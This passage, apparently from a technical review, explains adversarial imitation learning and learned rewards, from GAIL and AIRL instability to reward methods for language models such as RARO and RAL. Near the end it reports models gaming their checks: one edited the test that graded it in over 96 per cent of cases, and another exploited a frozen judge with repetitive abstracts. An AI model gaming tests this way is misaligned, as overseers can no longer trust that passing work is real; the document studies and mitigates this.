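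A discriminator becomes this confident when it can perfectly separate the expert's steps from the agent's. This is easy at the start of training, when the expert moves with purpose and the agent moves at random, and easier still if there are few recordings to memorise. Most of the agent's steps then receive almost no reward, while a step that resembles a recorded one can receive a very large reward. At the next update, the discriminator is trained on that step as an example of the agent's behaviour, which lowers the step's reward.

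*Clipping* puts a ceiling on the reward. In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call their version CREDO. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, give its formula as

min(−log(1 − D), δ)

Clipping with δ = 3 prevents the jump in reward between D = 0.99 and D = 0.999, but it also gives every step with D above 0.95 the same reward.

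Wang and colleagues report that switching to AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), also helps. AIRL's reward differs from GAIL's mainly when D is low. When a poor agent improves and D rises from 0.001 to 0.01, GAIL's reward rises by 0.009 and AIRL's by 2.3, so an agent that the discriminator easily recognises still learns which of its steps are less bad. The benefit can't come from high values of D, because at D = 0.999 the two rewards differ by only 0.001.

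Algorithms that store old experience face a further difficulty, because a reward computed with an earlier version of the discriminator may no longer be correct. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, recompute the reward with the latest discriminator each time the agent reuses a stored step. They also add a *gradient penalty* to the discriminator's loss, which discourages its output from changing steeply between similar inputs. With stored experience, their agents needed about a tenth as much practice as agents trained with earlier adversarial methods.

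### Searching for a better formula

At each step, an ideal discriminator gives the ratio of the expert's visits to the agent's. A *reward-assignment function* is any rule that turns this ratio into a reward. GAIL and AIRL use rules derived by hand from measures of the difference between two distributions. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for a rule instead.

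They started with four known formulas and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of them into new ones written as code. For each candidate, they trained an agent on a miniature version of the video game Space Invaders and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. After three hours and 200 candidates, the best formula was

0.5 × D × [tanh(x) + 1], where x = log D − log(1 − D)

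The table compares it with the four formulas the search started from. FAIRL is an earlier method derived from a different measure of distance.

| D | GAIL | AIRL | log D | FAIRL | Discovered formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 | −2.30 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 | −0.11 | −19.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 4.60 | −0.01 | −455 | 0.99 |
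| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.91 | −0.001 | −6,900 | 0.999 |

Chirra and colleagues then tested the formulas on two other miniature games and five simulated bodies, with 10 demonstrations per task and 16 seeds. The discovered formula beat the other four on the games. On the simulated bodies, it had the best average, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. FAIRL did badly throughout, as expected from its column.

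They suspect that the formula is steadier partly because it stays between 0 and 1, but their measurements make this doubtful. During training, most of the agent's steps had a D between 0.27 and 0.5, where GAIL's reward is also below 0.7, so an upper limit would seldom have applied. They also tried two other formulas with the same range, including one that used D itself as the reward, and both did worse. In the range of D that agents actually visit, the discovered formula stands out for how sharply it reduces the reward for poor steps. Under GAIL, a step with D = 0.5 gets about 5 times as much reward as one with D = 0.12. Under the discovered formula, it gets more than 100 times as much.

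How one restrains the discriminator matters at least as much as the formula. The next table gives average scores on the three games, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Restraint on the discriminator | Discovered formula | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
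| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

GAIL had the best score in two of the five rows, and its score ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 with the same formula. An engineer with an unstable GAIL agent might therefore do better to change the restraint before the formula. The discovered formula is also no more useful than GAIL's as a frozen reward, because it gives every step 0.25 once the agent matches the expert.

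### How the recordings affect early training

If a discriminator becomes overconfident by memorising, the number of demonstrations should affect how steadily it trains. Yoon and Seo (2026) provide some evidence of this in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*. They trained a discriminator to tell expert steps from a million steps of mixed quality, varying the number of expert demonstrations. With an ordinary loss, early training was unsteady, especially when the mixed-quality steps far outnumbered the expert ones.

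Their remedy is to guide the discriminator early in training with a rough estimate of its correct output. They estimate how likely each step is under the expert data and under the mixed data, using a cloned policy for the actions and a Gaussian mixture for the states. An extra loss term, whose weight falls during training, pulls D towards the value these two estimates imply. With this term, the discriminator learned faster and more steadily.

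Yoon and Seo write that the instability depends on both the distribution and the quantity of the demonstrations, but their plots vary only the quantity. Their discriminator also weights the examples in behavioural cloning instead of rewarding an agent. The weight is D / (1 − D), which is 9 at D = 0.9 and 999 at D = 0.999, so overconfidence does even more damage there than in GAIL. Their result makes it plausible that scarce demonstrations destabilise an AIRL reward early on, but nobody has yet shown this by varying the demonstrations in AIRL.

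### Rewards that favour long or short attempts

The sign of a reward can also bias an agent's behavior. GAIL's reward is never negative, and the agent receives no reward after an attempt ends, so it always gains by prolonging the attempt. This *survival bias* helps when the task is to stay upright but hurts when the task is to finish quickly.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the harm in an example with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the attempt ends. The agent instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's data and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The final step makes up half of the expert's data and a quarter of the agent's, so D is two-thirds and the reward is 1.10. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations and earns 0. With γ at 0.99, the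 agent's detour returns 2.44, which is more than the 1.78 from the expert's route.

As the agent loops more, the final step becomes rarer in its data and the reward for that step rises, but not nearly enough to correct the problem. Looping forever is worth 34.5 from state 2, and −log(1 − D) reaches 34.5 only when D is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. The agent stays stuck in the loop while the reward may hardly be changing.

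Survival bias can also make a useless reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the output of an untrained discriminator at 0.5, which gave the hopping robot described earlier a fixed positive reward. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behavioural cloning achieved.

Always-negative rewards such as log D have the opposite defect: they encourage the agent to end the attempt as soon as it can. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training it tends to be negative because the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations. If D is 0.1 on every step, each further step lowers the agent's total reward by 2.2, so the agent does best by falling over at once. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is why AIRL did poorly on the miniature games, which can end early.

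Kostrikov and colleagues propose treating "the attempt is over" as a state of its own and letting the discriminator score it. In the three-state example, the expert spends all its remaining time in that state. Even an ordinary reward of 0.69 per step there makes finishing worth 68.6, about twice the value of looping. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach or push a block, with 600 human demonstrations. An agent with GAIL's reward and no score for finished attempts failed completely, while their full method learned quickly.

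This version gives every ending the same score, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can hinder learning. Survival bias doesn't arise when attempts have a fixed length, as in the button task, so it can't explain the difficulties that Cao and colleagues had there with their imitation prior.

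### Fine-tuning that stalled

On the button task, Cao and colleagues trained a reward with AIRL on 50 demonstrations, then used comparisons either to fine-tune that reward or to train a residual on top of it. The agent's success rate levelled off at 20 per cent with fine-tuning and reached 100 per cent with the residual.

They also tracked the size of the gradient used to update the reward network's weights. At 400,000 steps, when training switched from demonstrations to comparisons, the gradient fell almost to zero and the reward stopped changing.

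Cao and colleagues attribute the instability to a switch between two kinds of loss. They say pre-training minimises a squared error on the demonstrations, while training on comparisons uses a logistic loss, so the gradients differ in size and direction. But AIRL also trains its discriminator with a logistic loss, not a squared error. Either the pre-training wasn't standard AIRL or the explanation is wrong about the loss.

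It is also unclear what went wrong with the reward, because Cao and colleagues write in one place that fine-tuning makes it worse and in another that the reward stops changing. If the reward stopped changing immediately, the 20 per cent is roughly what an agent can achieve with the AIRL reward alone, a figure they don't otherwise give.

A simpler explanation is that the scale of the pre-trained reward was too large. Each comparison's gradient is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. If the preferred clip leads by 0.2 points per step, its lead over 50 steps is 10 points, and the model assigns that choice a probability of 0.99995. The network then learns almost nothing more from that pair, even if it scores many individual steps badly. Dividing the reward by 10 before fine-tuning would reduce the lead to 1 point and raise 1 minus the probability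 from 0.00005 to 0.27.

This explanation holds only if the reward already ranked nearly all the pairs correctly, because a confident wrong answer produces a large gradient. The network may instead end in a function like tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs and shrinks the gradient whether the answer is right or wrong. The share of pairs ranked correctly just before and after the switch would help distinguish these explanations, but Cao and colleagues plot only the gradient.

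The comparison may also have been uneven, because the residual's advantage could come from the scale of the prior or the length of pre-training as well as from keeping the prior fixed. Too large a scale should stall a residual too, since it trains on the same loss. But the revised paper describes the imitation prior as "the bounded output of a discriminator". If that means D, the prior's rewards for two steps can differ by at most 1, so the residual can outweigh the prior anywhere. The fixed prior also came from a million steps of AIRL, while the fine-tuned network switched to comparisons at 400,000.

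D approaches 0.5 everywhere as the AIRL agent comes to match the expert, and Cao and colleagues froze the reward once that agent succeeded every time. If the prior is D, it would therefore contribute little, regardless of what the demonstrations covered.

All of this evidence comes from one task, so it does not show that fine-tuning a learned reward generally fails. It is still a good reason to check a reward's gradient and scale before fine-tuning it.

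### Different results from different seeds

Wang and colleagues ran several versions of GAIL 11 times on each of three simulated bodies, changing only the random seed. Three versions used *deterministic* policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. On average, more than 36 per cent of the runs with these versions failed, usually early, and never recovered. In the runs that succeeded, the policies learned fast and scored highly. Two versions with *stochastic* policies, which choose actions at random from a learned distribution, succeeded every time but took about ten times as long and tended to score lower.

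The failed runs began with rewards close to zero, which suggests a vicious circle. If an agent's first movements look nothing like the expert's, the discriminator confidently classifies them all as non-expert, and GAIL's reward barely differs from one movement to another. The agent then can't learn to move more like the expert. With a luckier seed, the agent's first movements overlap somewhat with the expert's, so the reward provides a usable signal.

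Wang and colleagues instead explain the failures with a theorem. They treat a deterministic policy as a bell-shaped distribution of actions whose variance shrinks to zero. The gradient contains the gap between the expert's action and the agent's, divided by the variance. This quotient grows without limit as the variance shrinks. For a gap of 0.1, it is 10 when the variance is 0.01 and 1,000 when the variance is 0.0001.

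But the theorem's formula also multiplies this quotient by the policy's probability density at the expert's action, which shrinks much faster than the quotient grows. The product is about 24 with the larger variance and practically zero with the smaller one. Under this formula, the gradient vanishes if the gap is fixed, and can explode only if the gap shrinks along with the spread of the distribution. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, since gradients did explode in four runs of one deterministic version.

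Imitation priors can also make results vary more between runs. When Cao and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the imitation prior gave a higher return than their other priors, but its results varied more over 10 seeds. They attribute the variation to the robot's sensitivity to how it starts.

The usual ways of reporting results can hide such failures. If 36 per cent of runs fail, a study with three seeds has a 26 per cent chance of recording no failures, and one with ten seeds has about a 1 per cent chance. The interquartile mean, which Cao and colleagues report, leaves out the worst quarter of the runs, so a method that fails completely on two seeds out of ten can score 100 per cent.

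### Starting the policy and the reward together

Starting an agent from a cloned policy can make it less dependent on luck, but in practice this helps little because the policy usually gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this happens because the reward starts out random, so training on it makes an already competent policy lose the behavior it learned from cloning.

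They prove an upper bound on how far the agent's return falls short of the expert's, averaged over K rounds of training. One term in the bound is

(1 / K) × [the expert's true lead over the first policy − its lead under the first reward]

Suppose the expert's return is 100, the cloned policy's is 80, and the random first reward rates them equally. The bracket is then 20, and over 100 rounds this term adds 0.2 to the average shortfall. Cloning reduces a different term, which measures how much the first policy's choices differ from the expert's. It does not make the first reward any less random.

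Xu and colleagues therefore set the first reward to the logarithm of the cloned policy's probability for each action, which requires no training beyond the cloning. As in the theory behind AIRL, the logarithm of the expert's policy equals the true reward plus a shaping term. Shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the difference between the expert's return and any other policy's stays the same, and the bracketed expression would be zero for a perfect clone.

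With a real clone from N demonstrations, the theorem bounds this term by a quantity proportional to

C × number of states × number of actions × H² / (K × N)

H is the length of an attempt, and C is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. The whole bound is better than the one Shani and colleagues proved in 2021 for training from scratch if N exceeds C × H × √(number of states × number of actions) / K. With 10,000 state-action pairs, attempts of 100 steps, 1,000 rounds and C = 10, this threshold is 100 demonstrations.

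The theorem gives no guarantee if the clone drifts into even one state that the expert never visits, because C is then infinite. Such drift is the main reason to prefer adversarial training to cloning. The proof also covers only environments with a finite number of states, which excludes the robot arm.

On eight simulated control tasks, the method learned at least as fast as six others, and on four of the tasks it came close to the expert with much less practice. Agents that started with a cloned policy and a random reward learned no faster than agents that started from scratch, and their training was unstable on two tasks. Starting with both a cloned policy and a pre-trained reward made learning faster and steadier. However, Xu and colleagues used only three seeds and didn't test the pre-trained reward with an untrained policy, so it isn't certain that the reward accounts for the gain.

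With a finite set of actions, this first reward is never positive because it is the logarithm of a probability, so in a task that can end early it would encourage the agent to end its attempt early. The eight tasks have attempts of fixed length, so this problem could not arise in them. The method makes training more stable but doesn't produce a reward that transfers better, because the logarithm of a cloned policy contains no information beyond what is in the policy.

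### Rewards that stay fixed

A reward that stays fixed during training can't jump, and the simplest way to get one from an adversarial method is to train the discriminator only once, before the agent starts to learn. D2-Imitation, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe, does this with expert steps and random steps. Each of the agent's steps then earns 1 if the discriminator's confidence exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis consider this more robust than GAIL when data are scarce or results vary widely, but less expressive, because it doesn't distinguish good steps from slightly better ones.

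A reward of 0 or 1 is never negative, so it keeps GAIL's survival bias. In the three-state example, the expert's route has a return of 1.99 and the detour has a return of 2.95. The discriminator was also trained only on expert and random behaviour. A half-trained agent's behaviour is neither, and if the discriminator wrongly classifies some of its steps as expert, no later update will correct the mistake.

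Several methods described earlier don't use a discriminator, including Score-Matching Motion Priors, FMP, SR-Reward and the loop-free method of Chen and colleagues. Their rewards don't depend on the agent's current behaviour, so the agent's progress can't change its reward and start a cycle. But they depend more heavily on the demonstrations. When an agent begins to exploit a mistakenly high score, an adversarial discriminator soon learns to lower it, while a fixed reward keeps giving that score. This may be why the half-cheetah that Azad and colleagues trained with live practice did worse with their fixed reward than with the true one.

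## Do rewards learned from demonstrations work for language models?

For a language model, a demonstration is usually a question with an expert's answer, such as a maths problem and its solution or a request for a poem and a published poem. The model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is an action, and the state is the question plus the text so far. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Demonstrations often leave this out and show only the expert's answer.

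For language models, behavioural cloning is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The main alternative is reinforcement learning with a *verifier*, a program that checks answers, for example by running tests on code. The model generates its own reasoning and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No program can check a poem or a grant proposal this way, but good examples of both are plentiful. A reward learned from those examples would make reinforcement learning possible on such tasks too.

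### RARO and its critic

In November 2025, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov introduced RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) in *Escaping the Verifier*. They wanted to train a policy to make the expert's answers as probable as possible. But an answer's probability is a sum over every reasoning trace that could lead to it, and there are far too many traces to compute that sum. RARO instead learns a reward whose best policy makes the expert's answers probable. As in AIRL, each update raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's own.

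The reward comes from a *critic*, a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. In the simplest design, the critic receives one answer and classifies it as the expert's or the policy's. As the policy improves, the critic's accuracy falls to chance and the reward becomes noise. RARO's critic therefore receives an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

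On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. It therefore maximises its expected reward by declaring a tie unless one answer is more than 55 per cent likely to be the expert's. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer instead and 0.6 for a tie. In training, the share of ties settled at about 70 per cent.

Adversarial training tends to be unstable, and Cai and colleagues take several steps to stabilise it. One model serves as both policy and critic, and each update mixes examples of both roles. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of all earlier answers, because the policy otherwise returns to old tricks that the critic no longer detects. They also discard overlong outputs and train both roles with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that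 score above the group's average.

To test these measures, they removed one at a time from a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of maths problems.

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% | Stable |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9% | Critic always declares a tie |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% | Policy's reward varies widely |
| No ties | 38.6% | Not described |
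| No stored answers | 35.4% | Rewards oscillate, then critic always declares a tie |
| Separate policy and critic | 39.4% | Not described |

RARO loses most of its advantage over SFT, which scored 35.7 per cent, when any one of the critic's reasoning, the paired comparison or the stored answers is removed. The standard deviations are about 2 points, so the benefit of a shared model is uncertain.

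### RARO's results

Cai and colleagues used three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath has about 103,000 maths problems with known answers. For poetry, they took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a request to go with each. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

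The table gives success rates in per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and a 7-billion-parameter model on the other tasks. In the "explanations" baseline, the model writes a rationale for each expert answer and then trains on both. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own.

| Method | Countdown | DeepMath | Poem beats the original |
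|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT with explanations | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Repeated DPO | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Probability of the expert's answer as reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | Not available |

RARO beat every method that had no verifier. On Countdown, the model learned to try combinations, reject those that came out too high or too low, and continue. Its accuracy rose to 61.3 per cent when it could reason with up to 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048. SFT stayed at 40.7 per cent regardless of the limit.

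The critic's job is easier on the mathematical tasks than it would be in its intended use. It receives a correct answer alongside the policy's, so if the two match, it can output a tie without solving the problem. If they differ, it still has to work out which is right, but one of them is the known answer that a verifier would use. Poetry is a better test of the method, though the evidence there is GPT-5's judgments of 256 poems, and the rewards oscillated during training. RARO also takes more computation than a verifier, because each step takes 15 to 32 per cent longer and there are more steps.

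The critic remains useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. The critic can therefore rank pairs that don't include an expert answer, unlike those it trained on. Selecting among existing answers is a milder test than retraining, which can teach a policy to exploit the critic's errors.

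### Judging one answer at a time

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, returned to the simpler design in which the judge sees a single answer. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), a separate judge outputs the probability that an answer came from the expert data, and this probability is the policy's only reward. The judge does no reasoning and does not see the policy's reasoning. If the judge becomes too accurate, RAL pauses its training so that the policy can catch up.

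They tested RAL on multiplying four-digit numbers, on a version of Countdown in which the model edits a program file, and on working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text code for its structure. The table gives success rates in per cent and the judge's size in billions of parameters.

| Training signal | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
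| Verifier | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1 (0.6) | 71.8 (1.7) | 77.3 (8) |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 (4) | 87.8 (32) | 81.6 (32) |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched training with the verifier on the first two tasks and beat it on the third, but RAL trained for longer. The judge's one real advantage is that it can give a near miss more reward than a wild guess. A verifier gives every wrong answer 0, so GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all the answers are wrong. But a learned reward isn't always worth using. On chemical formulas, SFT beat the best form of reinforcement learning by about 13 points.

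A smaller discriminator may learn only the style of the demonstrations. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained one to distinguish human bug fixes from a model's, starting both the discriminator and the policy from the same 7-billion-parameter model. When the discriminator's output was the only reward, the policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes passed the tests no more often. Demonstrations show the size of an edit directly but its correctness only implicitly. Their main method, VARL, therefore multiplies the discriminator's output by a verifier's score of 0 or 1. This raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent and kept the edits about as small as human ones.

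The discriminator can also rely on irrelevant features. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier.

Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles. Evaluators saw a real abstract and a generated one and had to identify which was generated. Five language models chose wrongly 35 per cent of the time for RAL's abstracts and at most 4 per cent for other systems' abstracts. Human evaluators with biomedical training chose wrongly 55 per cent of the time for RAL, 44 per cent for the starting model and 21 to 37 per cent for three leading commercial models. The 55 per cent figure has a margin of error of 9 points, so RAL's gain over the starting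 model is uncertain.

This measures how real an abstract looks, which is also what the model is rewarded for. The model received only a title, so it must have invented the preliminary findings in its later abstracts. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

### Rewards for the reasoning, and unfamiliar questions

When demonstrations include reasoning, a reward can score the steps as well as the answer. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapted AIRL to do this in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier on each token of a trace and converts its output, D, into a reward with AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D).

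A classifier trained only to tell expert traces from the policy's could succeed by recognising the expert's style. R-AIRL therefore counts a policy trace as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and adds expert traces with deliberate errors as bad examples. Answer matching accounts for much of the method's success. In one test on school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 56 per cent with it and 31 per cent without. R-AIRL needs no external verifier, but comparing final answers is much the same check as a verifier's.

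Fanconi and colleagues trained three models on each of three datasets, covering school arithmetic, medicine and a mixture of academic subjects. R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine cases and scored below a verifier in all nine. For each case, they chose the best of three versions, which scored every token, every fifteenth token or only the last. On arithmetic, one model reached 85.8 per cent with a score on only the last token and 38.4 per cent with a score on every token.

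They also tested rewards on questions unlike the demonstrations, whereas RARO and RAL were tested on held-out questions of the same kinds as in training. For each question, a model trained with SFT wrote 16 answers, and they used a reward learned from a different dataset to choose one. This beat a random choice in all 12 combinations. For example, rewards learned from arithmetic raised accuracy on medical questions by 3.0 and 5.5 points. The largest gains, 12.1 and 13.0 points, are less certain because they and two others are identical, to the decimal, to the gains from rewards learned on the same dataset as the questions, which may be a copying error.

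Policies trained on the learned reward did not clearly transfer to harder problems. On the AIME, a US mathematics competition, a model trained with SFT solved 3.5 per cent of the problems from 2024 and 3.1 per cent of those from 2025. The three R-AIRL versions solved between 2.2 and 4.3 per cent. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so these differences are less than one problem.

### Reading a reward from a model's probabilities

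A language model's own probabilities can provide a reward without a critic. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) presents *VeriFree*, a method in which the model writes a reasoning trace and the program then appends the expert's answer. The reward for the trace is the probability the model assigns to that answer.

One unusual word can make this probability tiny. If an answer has nine tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.01, the product of the probabilities is 0.004 but their average is 0.81. *RLPR* (2025) uses the average and subtracts the score the answer gets without the trace, so a trace gets no reward for an answer that was already likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cautions that this subtraction does not prove the trace caused the improvement.

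*RLP* (2025) applies a similar idea during pre-training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. The reward for a thought is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the actual next word, so any text can serve as a demonstration.

In RARO's experiments, a reward of this kind was the best alternative to RARO on DeepMath at all three model sizes, but it barely improved on the starting model in Countdown. Cai and colleagues suspect that the starting model's probabilities contained too little information. Another possible reason is that Countdown puzzles and requests for poems have many good answers, but only the expert's answer counts toward this reward.

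*LC-ERD* (2026) argues that a model trained to predict text already contains a reward function. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. According to the paper, the logits are the expected returns that maximum-entropy IRL would infer from the same text, so subtracting the value of the next state from a token's logit gives the reward for that token.

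But training determines the logits in each state only up to a constant. Adding b(s) to every logit in state s leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward. This is the same shaping ambiguity as in AIRL, so the reward for a single token is arbitrary. If γ is 1 and the value at the end of an answer is fixed at zero, the intermediate additions cancel, and the reward for the whole answer is its log-probability plus an amount that depends only on the question. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) also starts from maximum-entropy IRL and uses the average log-probability per token as a reward.

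### The reference model as a reward prior

Many engineers already use log-probability as a reward without calling it one. When they train a language model with reinforcement learning, they usually penalise it for moving away from a *reference model*, typically a frozen copy from before this training. For a given question, the policy π maximises

average of r(a) − β × average of [log π(a) − log π_ref(a)]

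where r(a) is the reward for answer a, π_ref is the reference model, and both averages are over the policy's own answers. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging the terms gives

average of [r(a) + β log π_ref(a)] + β × average of [−log π(a)]

The last average is the policy's entropy, so the penalty has the same effect as adding β log π_ref(a) to the reward and giving the policy an entropy bonus. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β).

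Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, give conditions under which the added term represents a real reward. If people choose their words according to the maximum-entropy model for some unknown reward, the reference model imitates them perfectly, and β matches the randomness of their choices, then training maximises the sum of the unknown reward and r. The reference model therefore acts as a reward prior, and r corresponds to the residual in *Residual Reward Models*.

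Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns two answers log-probabilities of −20 and −50. The prior contributes −2 for the first answer and −5 for the second, a difference of 3 units of reward. If r is the same for both, the trained policy will be e³⁰ (about 10 trillion) times as likely to produce the first answer as the second. If r is 3 units higher for the second, the two will be equally likely.

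If r ranges only from 0 to 1, as with a verifier or RAL's judge, it cannot make up a difference of 3. The prior then determines which answer scores higher, as a fixed prior does when the residual is too small. RARO instead sets β to 0.001, so the same two answers differ by only 0.03 and the critic can easily outweigh the prior.

The prior also depends on the length of the answer. If every token has a log-probability of −1, an answer of 20 tokens scores −20 and one of 50 tokens scores −50, so the penalty favours the shorter answer only because of its length. Averaging over tokens, as in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, removes this difference, but the result is no longer the usual penalty.

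Wang and colleagues point out that the prior and the entropy bonus can have different weights. They tested separate weights on three simulated bodies, not on language models. An ant that had learned to run forwards received an extra reward for moving sideways. Its total reward was 5,568 with separate weights, 4,019 with the usual penalty and 4,875 with no further training. On a hopping robot, both kinds of further training lowered the total reward. The separate weights gave the prior 100 times as much influence on the ant and 10 times as much on the hopper, so the improvement over the usual penalty may come from a stronger prior.

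### Answers that nobody demonstrated

A discriminator is trained on the expert's answers and the policy's. Its output for any other answer depends on how the network generalises, and it could give 0.99 to any number of nonsensical answers. A reference model can't give high probabilities to unlimited answers, because its probabilities must add up to 1. At most e²⁰ (about 485 million) answers to a question can have a log-probability of −20 or higher. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, so nearly all of them must score below −20.

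This limits how many answers can score well, but not which ones. With a reference model, too, the demonstrations don't determine which of two unfamiliar answers scores higher, and a correct answer in an unusual form may score badly. A bad answer can also be quite probable. In Damani and colleagues' version of Countdown-Code, a model could cheat by editing the test that checked its answer, and 10 per cent of the demonstrations did so. They trained a model on these demonstrations with SFT, then trained it further using the flawed test as a verifier. Even with the strongest penalty they tried, β = 0.01, the model cheated more than 96 per cent of the time.

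The penalty was too small to prevent cheating. If the reference model cheats 10 per cent of the time, a policy that always cheats in the same ways as that model has a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.3. With β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.023, while a successful cheat gets a reward of 1. A much larger β might have prevented this, but would also have made it harder to learn anything new.

With VARL, which adds a discriminator, the model cheated 1 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the demonstrations and half of the policy's answers cheat, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, for a cheating answer and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, for an honest one. The reward for a cheating answer therefore falls as the policy cheats more often. Cheating rose briefly early in training, then fell almost to zero.

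This correction works only while the discriminator keeps learning. Bou and colleagues used a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, to train a model to write research abstracts. The judge was given a real abstract for comparison and told that the real ones were biomedical. The model's reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With RAL's judge, which kept training on the model's latest abstracts, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they covered about as wide a range of topics as before training.
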